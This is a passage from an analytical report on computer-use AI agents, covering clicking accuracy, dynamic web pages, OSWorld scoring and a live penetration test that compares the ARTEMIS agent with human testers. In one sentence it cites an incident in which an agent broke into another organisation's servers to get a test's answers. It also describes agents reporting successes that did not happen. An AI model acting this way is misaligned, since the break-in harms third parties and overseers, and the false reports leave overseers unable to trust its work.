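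Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.5% (109 of the 200 cases), and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 98.5% (197). A week later, Ziegler reported in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% (195). The two-case difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be chance, and Ziegler treats them as level. The 88-case difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is far too large to be chance.

The jump between the two Opus models is partly a recovery. According to Ziegler, recent Opus models had been getting worse at this skill, and 54.5% was a low point. In *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026), Ziegler adds that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 and far better than Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is a cheaper model with the same limit on image size as Opus 4.6, so the larger screenshots that Opus 4.7 accepts can't fully explain the improvement. A developer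 who chose Opus 4.6 over Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026 because it was the stronger model overall would have got less accurate clicks. XBOW did not use Opus 4.6 for logging in.

XBOW's benchmark is private, so nobody outside the company can check how it chose the cases or run other models on them. XBOW also has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents can test websites, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it early access to their models. But it doesn't depend on any single model, and it published a poor result for a leading one. The large gap is credible for these particular buttons, but it is weaker evidence of how often an agent misses on a whole site, where many controls are bigger.

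### Ten clicks in a row

A modest error rate per click can ruin a task that needs many clicks. Suppose that a task requires *n* correct clicks, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that errors are independent, meaning that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely. With one try per click, the chance of completing the sequence is

*p*ⁿ

If the agent can try each click up to *k* times, it fails on a click only by missing *k* times running, so the chance becomes

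(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ

If tries are independent, Opus 4.6's accuracy of 54.5% per try gives ten clicks a 0.545¹⁰ chance, or about 0.2%, of all succeeding on the first try. With up to three tries per click, the chance of missing a given button every time is 0.455³, or about 9.4%, so each click succeeds 90.6% of the time and all ten succeed about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per click | Ten clicks, one try each | Ten clicks, up to three tries each |
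|---|---|---|
| 54.5% (Opus 4.6) | 0.2% | 37% |
| 97.5% (GPT-5.5) | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 98.5% (Opus 4.7) | 86% | Over 99.9% |

Even the two-case difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 becomes a gap of eight percentage points over ten clicks. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.7's accuracy runs from about 95.7% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a 64% to 95% chance of completing all ten clicks without retries.

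If an agent can retry without limit, missed clicks slow it down. At 54.5% accuracy, it needs about 18 clicks on average to make ten correct ones. This fits Ziegler's comment that Opus 4.6 could still log in, but more slowly.

Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. Clicks differ in difficulty. XBOW's benchmark consists of small buttons, while a log-in form also has wide text boxes that are easy to hit. Hard clicks may also occur together, for example when a site puts its controls in a model's blind zone. At the extreme, an agent might hit every button on 54.5% of sites and miss every button on the others. Its average accuracy would be the same, but it would complete 54.5% of the ten-click sequences, and retrying would not help.

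Retries tend to repeat the same mistake. The NorthCUA team ran its largest model three times on the 564 items of OSWorld-G, and about 9.8% of the answers were wrong. If the errors were independent, the model should have missed fewer than one item all three times, but it missed 34. On ScreenSpot-Pro, three tries raised its score only from 93.3% to 95.6%, while independent errors would have raised it above 99.9%. The 37% in the table therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do by just trying again.

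However, these repeated answers all came from an unchanged screenshot. A working agent can check the result of its click and try something else. It might zoom in, select the control by its reference in the accessibility tree, or move to it with the Tab key and press Enter. Vardanyan's agent has instructions never to repeat a failed action. An agent with these alternatives can do much better than its clicking accuracy suggests, but only if it detects the miss.

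A missed click can also change the page, so the next attempt starts from a different state. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use materials-science software, includes a review of runs by one model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. The agent made at least one grounding error in about 30% of the screen-based runs inspected, and it recovered in only half of the runs with errors. In one task, it had to arrange two sets of measurements side by side, but it kept clicking toolbar icons that resembled the right one. Each wrong click opened another data grid. By step 40 there were 19 grids, and the agent ran out of steps before selecting the two sets.

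## Following pages that change over long tasks

Grounding tests use a fixed screenshot, so the target is still in place when the model answers. Many real web pages have dynamic interfaces, in which scripts change the content without a full reload, sometimes while the visitor does nothing. In a task of several hundred steps, an agent has to notice those changes, remember what it has already done and check that each action worked.

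### Why a screenshot is not the state of a page

Even a perfectly sharp screenshot leaves out part of what an agent needs to know. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a computer at time *t* as

*s*ₜ = (*v*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

Here *v* is the visible interface, *h* is hidden application state such as the clipboard or unsaved changes, *p* is stored material such as files, *r* is the state of running programs, and *c* is the task context, including any corrections from the user. A screenshot renders this state, *o*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ), and two different states can look almost the same. For example, a saved and an unsaved document may differ on screen by one character in the title bar.

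Content can also arrive late. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) shows two consecutive screenshots from a run in which GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog. The dialog appears only in the second, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later without doing anything in between. An agent that relied on the first screenshot alone would conclude that its action had failed and might repeat it. On a web form, this could cause a duplicate submission.

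Researchers testing an unusually fast harness found that it could make an agent slower overall, because the agent spent more time waiting and took more steps. The harness can return a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action. Ordinary harnesses take two to three seconds, which happens to give the application time to respond.

Virtual scrolling also hides content in long lists. The page builds only the rows near the visible part of the list and replaces them as the visitor scrolls. A table of 5,000 user accounts might have only 40 rows in the DOM at any moment, so neither a screenshot nor a search of the DOM would find the rest. An agent that counted the administrators in those rows could get the wrong total without seeing an error message.

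Shadow DOM can hide elements from text tools, much as embedded frames do. It is a private tree that a component, such as a date picker, attaches to one of the page's elements. The browser draws it with the rest of the page, but ordinary searches of the main DOM skip it, so a log-in box inside it may be missing from the text that the model receives.

### A click on a moving pop-up

The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes a harmless task in which the page changes between when the agent looks at it and when it clicks. The agent must open a hotel's booking page on a mock travel site and select a suite. A promotional pop-up covers part of the search results and moves continuously around the screen.

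In the first screenshot, the pop-up is at the upper right. The agent locates the close button and sends a click there, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives, so the click misses. The second screenshot shows the pop-up at the lower left, and the agent's click there misses for the same reason. In the third screenshot, the pop-up is at the middle right. The agent notes that the pop-up "keeps reappearing", but it never closed.

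The model had located the button correctly in each screenshot. If a button moves sideways at *u* pixels per second and the click arrives *d* seconds after the screenshot, the button has moved *ud* pixels. An agent that aims for the centre of a button *w* pixels wide misses when

*ud* > *w*/2

An agent that clicks where it saw the center of a 24-pixel button three seconds earlier will miss if the button is moving faster than four pixels per second. More reasoning about the screenshot doesn't help, because it lengthens the delay.

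Interfaces that keep changing like this are an extreme case and appear in only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks. More often, a page shifts once, for example when a cookie notice loads and pushes everything down, and the agent can recover by taking a second screenshot. An agent that selects the button by its reference in the accessibility tree can often avoid the problem, because the software looks up the button's position at the moment of the click. This works only if the tool can read the button, which it may not be able to do inside frames or shadow DOM.

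### Recognising what an action changed

To detect a missed click, an agent has to compare the screen before and after the click. Pillai and colleagues used recordings of people doing office work on Linux desktops to test whether models can work out what changed between screenshots.

One test has 1,550 pairs of screenshots, each showing the page just before and just after a single action. The model has to name the type of action and give its details, such as the text the person typed. Human reviewers discarded any pair that more than one action could explain. The researchers scored recognition of each action type with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and equals 1 for a perfect result.

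| Action | Best F1 for the type | Best accuracy on the exact detail |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | Scored by distance |
| Typing text | 0.95 | 84.4% (the text) |
| Drag | 0.75 | Scored by distance |
| Scroll | 0.70 | 90.9% (the direction) |
| Key command | 0.66 | 46.4% (the keys) |

Key commands probably come last because many of them barely change the screen. A working agent has an advantage over the models in this test because it has a record of the action it just sent, but it still has to determine whether that action took effect.

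The other test is closer to an agent's problem on a long task. The model receives three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart in the original recording, and has to put them in their original order. In 105 of the 463 cases, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model has to exclude it. The model isn't told whether there is a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and a random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

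Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, with 65.1% of cases fully correct when there was no decoy and 65.7% when there was one. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 97.1% of the decoys in one setting but got the complete answer right in only 51.4% of those cases. Evidently, it could identify the screenshot that didn't belong but often couldn't put the other two in order. Including a description of the task improved decoy detection by 6.9 percentage points on average but made ordering slightly worse when there was no decoy.

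This kind of mistake could affect security testing. To check whether one customer can see another's records, a tester may keep two nearly identical windows open, each logged in to a different test account. An agent that mixed up the windows, or treated an old screenshot as current, could report a weakness that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The study covers offline office work and finished before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a current agent would make this mistake on a website.

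### Reaching an exact setting

Some controls require a precise click. To set a slider to 70%, for example, an agent must find the slider and then pick the point on it that corresponds to 70%. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,209 screenshots, 701 of them from websites. For each screenshot, the model gave one point to locate the control and another to produce the requested setting.

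UGround-7B, a small open model trained to locate controls, had the best result on web pages, reaching the right setting in 32.8% of cases. It located the right control in 62.0% of cases, but almost half of those attempts did not reach the right setting. Its average result across web, desktop and mobile screens was 22.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash located 47.0% of the web controls and reached 11.8% of the settings. The gaps were largest for continuous controls such as sliders, while step buttons, which raise or lower a value by a fixed amount, were easier.

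The researchers then had a second model provide hints. A written description of the target barely changed Gemini's web score, from 11.8% to 11.9%. Adding a suggested box around the target raised it to 27.2%. Most of the error that this help corrected therefore came from choosing the wrong place on the screen.

These scores are a poor guide to current agents. The commercial models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and click accuracy has improved greatly since then. The test also allowed only one attempt on a still image, so the models could not correct the setting or type it in. The finding most likely to last is that locating a control and setting it correctly are separate skills. A test that counts clicks inside a control's outline measures only the ability to locate it.

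### Tests on four web applications

A system that must finish real web tests faces all of these problems at once. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) describes a system that turns plain-English instructions into repeatable browser tests, using both the DOM and screenshots. The researchers, who work at IBM, Docusign and Salesforce, ran 176 scenarios on a shop, a business dashboard, a content-management system and a banking portal.

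The first version succeeded in 55% of scenarios and the final version in 93%. Much of the gain came from handling page changes better. Adding pauses after navigation and form submissions raised the success rate from 84% to 93%, and timing failures fell from 25% to 5%. Another large gain came from going directly to a page's address instead of clicking one of several links to it.

However, the 93% success rate includes every scenario in which at least 80% of the steps worked. When every step had to work, the rate was 71%. For complex scenarios, those with eight or more steps, many dialogs or virtual scrolling, the reported rate was 78% to 85%. That is above the 71% average for all scenarios, so it almost certainly also includes scenarios in which some steps failed, and the share of complex scenarios that worked from beginning to end must be lower.

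The researchers attribute 42% of the remaining failures to content that the server pushed to the page at unpredictable times, and 35% to long workflows in which dialogs reset. Shadow DOM boundaries and embedded frames account for the other 23%. These percentages describe only about 12 scenarios (7% of 176), so frames and shadow DOM caused about three failures. The researchers say workarounds for shadow DOM exist but they hadn't implemented them, which makes this problem look easier to fix than the first two.

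They also tested the system's security checks on 47 weaknesses that they had already found by hand in the four applications. It detected 78% of the access-control weaknesses and 95% of those in how the applications handled user input, with false-positive rates of 12% and 3%, respectively. It can't detect a server weakness that produces no visible sign in the browser. The rates could be quite different on an unfamiliar site, because the test used few weaknesses, all in applications that the researchers had studied beforehand.

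### From two-minute jobs to work that takes hours

The original OSWorld consists mostly of short tasks that take a person about two minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when taking one action at a time. Information in OSWorld 2.0's tasks is spread across emails, files and websites, and some of it changes during the task.

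In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form following rules that a manager posted in a chat channel. While the agent is reading other requests, the manager sends a message allowing an exception for a camera. A later message raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice both messages and correct the entries that are now wrong. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed an approval recorded in another message.

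Short tasks weren't necessarily easy either. Of those that would take a person less than half an hour, 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, based on the agents' average scores. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that sees the screen once every few seconds may never manage it.

Scores on the OSWorld tests now range from about 20% to over 85%, depending mainly on the tasks and the scoring rule. Binary scoring gives credit only for fully completed tasks, while partial scoring gives credit for each part completed. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points per task.

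| Date | Tasks | Scoring rule | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OSWorld, 369 tasks | Binary | Best at launch | 12.2% |
| June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original | Binary | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Binary | Best reported | Over 85% |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Binary | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, the same runs | Partial | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% |
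| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, run by OpenAI | Almost certainly partial | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| September 2026 | 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 | Partial | GPT-6 Astra | 76.9% |

People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld tasks, so the leading agents are now well ahead of them on short desktop jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates from simulated delays that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% and Sol scored 65.7%. Astra's score fits partial-credit scoring much better than binary scoring. Aggarwal and colleagues gave partial credit and measured 75.0% and 76.9% for Astra at two levels of reasoning effort.

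### Whole tasks and parts of tasks

The June figure of 20.6% and the September figure of 72.6% measure different things, so they don't show that performance more than tripled in three months. An imaginary benchmark of 100 tasks, each with ten equal parts, can illustrate the difference.

| Agent | What it completes | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten parts of 20 tasks and four parts of the other 80 | 20% | 52% |
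| B | Seven parts of every task | 0% | 70% |
| C | All ten parts of 50 tasks and four parts of the other 50 | 50% | 70% |

Agent A's binary score and agent B's partial score are close to the two published figures, but B finishes none of its tasks. Agent C has the same partial score as B and finishes half its tasks. A partial score of 70% on this benchmark is compatible with any binary score from 0% to 70%.

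No formula converts between partial and binary scores. If each task had ten parts and an agent succeeded at each part independently, a partial score of 54.8% would mean a binary score of about 0.2%. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, even though they have more than ten checks each, because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

Real agents with nearly the same partial-credit score can also finish different numbers of tasks. Three of XLANG Lab's configurations scored between 49.1% and 49.5% with partial credit, but their binary scores were 13.0% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for Opus 4.7 and 18.5% for Opus 4.8. The two Claude models took one action at a time.

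The fairest comparison in the table is between partial scores, which rose from 54.8% for Opus 4.8 in June to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is a large gain, but the two models ran in different harnesses, and partial scores don't show how many more tasks the newer model finishes.

In security testing, the better scoring rule depends on the task. Partial credit suits a list of findings, because a penetration test that finds seven of a site's ten weaknesses is still useful to the owner. A binary score is more relevant when the agent must complete a whole sequence to find a weakness, such as logging in, completing a form and getting through three dialogs.

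Binary scores fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed a task of more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high. The best binary result cost about $72 per task.

### Which errors remain

A binary score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 305 desktop tasks into a sequence of subgoals, 9.2 on average, and an agent generally has to complete one before it can attempt the next. A task counts as complete when the agent achieves every subgoal that human annotators considered possible.

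Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, completing 77.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, completed 74.4%, but it achieved 93.2% of the subgoals, compared with 86.7% for Opus 4.8. The two models evidently failed at different points, with Luna tending to fail near the end. If their failed tasks were of typical length, Luna left about 27% of the subgoals in those tasks undone and Opus 4.8 about 60%.

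Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on *OSWorld-Pro* and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Both scores count only fully completed tasks, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the gap. *OSWorld-Pro* tests long sequences, rarer applications and unfamiliar versions of Linux, while many OSWorld 2.0 tasks depend on information that the agent has to find or that changes during the task.

Basic clicking was seldom the main obstacle for the leading models. On *OSWorld-Pro*, 92.5% of Opus 4.8's clicks moved it closer to a subgoal, compared with 74.3% of its drags and mouse movements. The figure for drags and movements was 41.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so this weakness has shrunk quickly. Some open models still missed ordinary buttons.

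Agents also persist with actions that achieve nothing. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. When a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu lacked the option the task called for, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. A tester with a week to cover a whole site doesn't have time for many searches of that length for a page or setting that doesn't exist.

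Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found the same problem when they reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged that the agent had actually failed in 122 of these. In 36 of the 122, the decisive error was repeating an action without detecting that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Clicking the wrong place or choosing the wrong control was the decisive error in only nine. More than half of the 150 runs came from a collection published in 2025, so the proportions may not describe the newest models. However, Opus 5's 59 wasted steps suggest that the problem still occurs.

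This error should be fairly easy to catch. A harness could compare consecutive screenshots and flag repeated actions that change nothing. Dong and colleagues propose such a check, but they haven't tested it, and it would need to allow for pages that load slowly.

On OSWorld 2.0, agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. They tended to lose track of instructions, miss new messages, guess when they should have asked the user, and submit work without checking it. In an expense-claim task, one agent read the rules and compared the receipts with the bank records, but some of the details were wrong by the time it submitted the claim, and better vision alone would not have prevented that.

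### How far the scores can be trusted

Dong and colleagues concluded that automatic scoring was wrong in 15.3% of the 150 failure verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task acceptably but the checker rejected its answer. In seven, the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery, and one web task ended at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to block automated visitors. Another five cases were too unclear to judge.

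Two AI models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Individual reviewers' estimates of the error rate on those 104 runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, so the 15.3% figure is approximate. Without screenshots, each AI model changed its verdict on 12 or 13 runs and found far fewer cases where a checker had rejected a correct answer.

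The error rate for the 57 OSWorld failures was 17.5%. Applying that rate to a model that scores 83.5% would add about three points, because 17.5% of the remaining 16.5% is 2.9%. The true adjustment for a leading model could be larger, since no agent can complete an impossible task, and such tasks make up a growing share of the failures as agents improve. If 3% of tasks were impossible, they would account for 6% of the failures of an agent that scores 50% and 19% of the failures of one that scores 84%. Small score differences near the top of OSWorld-Verified therefore mean little.

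These corrections would all raise the scores, but Dong and colleagues didn't check the successes, and correcting any wrong passes would lower the scores. A checker that looks only at the final result may accept work that doesn't meet the request. In XLANG Lab's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a checker that looked only at the stops would also accept a driving route. Wang and colleagues cite a more serious recent incident at OpenAI, in which an agent broke into another organisation's servers to obtain a test's answers.

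OSWorld 2.0 had two people complete each task independently, then ran several leading agents on it to find loopholes in the checker and cases where it rejected correct answers. This should make its scores more reliable than those of older tests. But agents could still complete part of the work through code instead of the screen, so a correct pass may not show that an agent can use the interface.

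*OSWorld-Pro* uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether an agent has achieved each subgoal. Its judgements matched those of the human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between people. It was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, so the final scores use the annotators' decisions on that question. Its judgements also placed four Claude models above GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so they showed no obvious bias towards its own work. A single misjudged subgoal can turn a completed task into a failure. With 305 tasks, a score near 77% also has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. The top six models are 3.3 points apart, which is too close to rank them.

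## What text-only agents missed in a live penetration test

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares what human professionals and text-only agents found on the same live network. It gives more direct evidence of what a security tester loses without a screen than office tasks and desktop benchmarks do. The agents missed a serious weakness that most of the people found through a browser. The researchers attributed this to the agents' lack of a browser, but some of their own evidence suggests another cause.

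### The network and the testers

The network belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 connected machines. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies the university as Stanford. Most of the machines ran Unix-type systems, but there were also a few Windows computers and various embedded devices. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Each professional got an account with a student's permissions and a virtual machine loaded with common testing tools. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine.

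The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model assigns jobs to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The sub-agents work through a command line. The supervisor can search the web but has no browser tool for viewing pages or clicking on them.

ARTEMIS ran in two versions. A1 used GPT-5 throughout, while A2 switched between several supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They also tried five existing agents, one of them with two different models, for a total of six setups. Three of the six found nothing, for reasons unrelated to the screen.

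### Scores and rankings

Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity:

*S* = Σ (*TC*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ)

*W* is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informative. *TC* combines the difficulty of detecting the weakness, *D*, with the difficulty of exploiting it, *E*, each on a scale from 1 to 10. It is *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the weakness and *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that the conditions for it were present, so an unproven finding could score very little.

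| Rank | Tester | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-ranked person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS A2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-ranked person | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS A1 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5, the best existing agent | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

A2 came second with nine valid findings, ahead of nine of the ten people. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The often-quoted $18 an hour is for A1, which came seventh.

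The human testers were much more precise than ARTEMIS. Of their 71 submissions, one was invalid and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 submissions in total, including six invalid ones and one duplicate.

The ranking is fairly weak evidence about how agents compare with professionals. Each version of ARTEMIS ran once, on one network, and most penetration tests last a week or two. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The security tester who writes the newsletter Rigorous AppSec (2026) objects that the professionals had only a standard set of tools, and that commercial scanners could have found many of the weaknesses, perhaps most. The models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe current agents. But three individual cases still help show what a browser adds.

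### The console that ARTEMIS missed

TinyPilot is a small device that lets an administrator operate another computer through a web page, which shows that computer's screen and passes on mouse movements and keystrokes. Several of these devices on the network didn't require a login, so anyone who could open the page could control the connected Windows machine.

Lin and colleagues report that eight of the ten people found this weakness. ARTEMIS found the device but missed the weakness. It searched online for known problems with that version of TinyPilot, submitted two minor configuration faults, and moved on.

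The researchers rated the open console critical, but gave it the lowest possible difficulty because exploiting it only meant using the device as its makers intended. Exploiting it was therefore worth 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 points. The configuration faults earned A1 3.8 points. Finding the open console wouldn't have changed the rank of either version. A2 would have had 105.2 points, still behind the highest-ranked person, and A1 63.2, still behind the person in sixth place. The console would matter more to a real client than it does in this scoring system, because a critical weakness that anyone can exploit is usually the first thing to fix.

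However, the missing browser may not be the only reason ARTEMIS missed the console. The highest-ranked person had a browser and didn't report the console either. In the full list of findings, seven people seem to have reported it, and an eighth reported other weaknesses on the same devices. At least three people also found that the devices accepted a default password on a command-line service. Lin and colleagues rated that critical too, and a tester can find it without a graphical interface. A1 didn't report it, and A2's closest finding, about management systems with default or missing passwords, doesn't mention TinyPilot.

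### A status code mistaken for a log-in

ARTEMIS tried default passwords and reported that it had logged in after the web server returned "200 OK", the code for a request handled normally. But the log-ins had failed. The server had sent ARTEMIS back to the log-in page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded normally.

In what was probably one of these cases, A1 wrongly reported that another make of remote console accepted its default password, and rated the finding critical. ARTEMIS's checking module evidently didn't catch the mistake. If it repeated the request and looked at the same code, it would have got the same misleading answer.

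Lin and colleagues point out that a person using a browser would avoid this error, because the log-in form would still be on the screen. They expect better computer-use agents to reduce such errors. But the evidence was probably also available as text. Unless a script built the form in the browser, the page that ARTEMIS received contained the HTML for a password box. An agent could also have requested a page that only a logged-in user can open. Instead, ARTEMIS treated the request's status code as proof of a log-in. The terminal agent had a similar problem with ServiceNow, which returned a success code although nothing had changed.

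Agents that can see a screen also report successes that didn't happen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a browser agent that said it had saved a file it never wrote, and another that reported an interface change that hadn't happened. In 26.3% of the failures in that study, the screen evidence from the agent's tools was out of date, nonexistent or inconsistent with the live target. A screenshot would have helped ARTEMIS only if the agent had taken it after the log-in attempt and checked it for the form.

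### An old server that browsers would not load

The agents did better than the people in the third case. Dell servers contain a small management computer, called an iDRAC, that lets administrators control them remotely. Six of the ten people found an iDRAC with a modern web page that still accepted its default password. An older iDRAC had the same weakness, but modern browsers refused to load its page because its encryption was outdated. According to Lin and colleagues, the people gave up at that point. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool and proved the weakness.

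The researchers' claim that nobody else found this weakness may conflict with their list of findings. The list has six reports by human testers of default passwords on these management computers, and one report's title mentions an iDRAC6, the same generation as one of A1's finds. Either that tester named the wrong model or at least one person did get into an older one. Readers can't tell which because the published list leaves out the addresses.

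*Rigorous AppSec* argues instead that old encryption shouldn't stop any skilled tester, and that the result shows a gap in people's training. That seems right, as the human testers also had command-line tools on their virtual computers. ARTEMIS used the right tool by default because it worked in text, while the human testers had to think of switching. A computer-use agent restricted to a modern browser would have had no way past the refusal, which is a good reason to give an agent both a screen and a command line.

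### Was the screen the problem?

Lin and colleagues explain the missed console in two ways. When comparing ARTEMIS with the human testers, they call its inability to use a browser a key limitation. Elsewhere, they conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill to exploit weaknesses but was held back by its ability to recognise patterns of weakness.

The second conclusion comes from trials with hints, in which the researchers had A1 look for four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, including the open console. They tested each weakness at five levels of help, from a detailed hint down to just the host, and ran each combination once for up to two hours. The table also gives the number of findings A1 submitted in each trial, whether or not they included the target weakness.

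| Weakness | High hint | Medium | Low | Informational | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server that accepts forged senders | Found (2) | Found (3) | Found (3) | Missed (3) | Missed (3) |
| Database flaw in a log-in page | Found (1) | Missed (0) | Missed (1) | Missed (6) | Missed (3) |
| Script flaw in a profile page | Found (1) | Missed (0) | Found (1) | Missed (0) | Missed (2) |
| Open remote console | Missed (0) | Found (1) | Missed (2) | Missed (1) | Found (2) |

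A1 found the right weakness in seven of the 12 trials with a high, medium or low hint, but in only one of the eight with less help. In those eight, it often submitted a different weakness on the same host, and each of these was minor, simple or impossible to exploit. This fits the idea that A1 could exploit a weakness once it knew what to look for.

The console results don't follow that pattern, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Lin and colleagues write in the text that ARTEMIS found the console only with the medium and high hints. Their table shows that it succeeded with the medium hint and with the host alone, and submitted nothing with the high hint.

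The table is more likely to be right. Lin and colleagues also write that ARTEMIS submitted at least one finding in all but four trials, and the table has exactly four trials with no submissions. One of those is the console trial with the high hint. If ARTEMIS had found the console in that trial, only three trials would have no submissions.

The difference between the text and the table affects which of the two explanations is more plausible. The text implies that ARTEMIS needed a lot of help to find the console, but if the table is right, it once found the console when given only the host, so it could recognise and exploit the weakness without a screen. It had missed the console on the full network, where there were thousands of other hosts and it tended to submit a finding and move on. But with the high hint it ran out of time without submitting anything, which suggests that using the console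 through text was still difficult. With only one trial at each hint level, chance could also explain which two of the five trials succeeded.

A hint that describes an open console gives the agent much of what a screenshot would have shown it. Success with a hint is evidence that ARTEMIS could exploit the weakness with text tools, but not that it would still have missed the console if it could see the screen. The trials also used only A1, so they don't explain why the stronger version missed the console.

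Other research offers some support for the idea that agents fail to recognise what they have found. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested an older version of PentestGPT in which a person ran the commands and described the screen whenever a step needed a graphical interface. The system completed about half the sub-tasks on the two targets it never finished. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, it already had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific idea to test. Adding a memory of earlier findings didn't help. This suggests that a description of the screen isn't always enough, but the study doesn't isolate the steps that needed a graphical interface, so it can't settle what happened with a browser-based console.

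### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An agent might miss a weakness like the open console because it can't see the page, because it can't operate the page, or because it doesn't recognise what the page means. These correspond roughly to gaps in the perceptor, the executor and the planner. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of improvement when researchers add one thing at a time to a text-only agent:

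| Why the agent misses the weakness | Add screenshots only | Add screenshots and screen control | Add a hint but no screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't see the page | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| It can't operate the page | No change | Improves | No change |
| It doesn't recognise the weakness | No change | No change | Improves |

Lin and colleagues ran only the trials in the last column. A clear improvement there counts against the explanation that the agent can't operate the page, but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The causes may also overlap, since a weakness can be easier to recognise in a picture than in code.

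*WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks, isolated the effect of screenshots by running the same models with and without them. Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 59.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 67.1% to 51.2%. In the WorkArena office tasks, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree improved the strongest models' results by only one to four points. How much a screenshot helps evidently depends on how many of the tasks need one. A security experiment should therefore include some weaknesses that show only on the screen and others that show equally well in text. If screenshots improved results on both kinds by the same amount, the gain would probably come from something other than the visual evidence.

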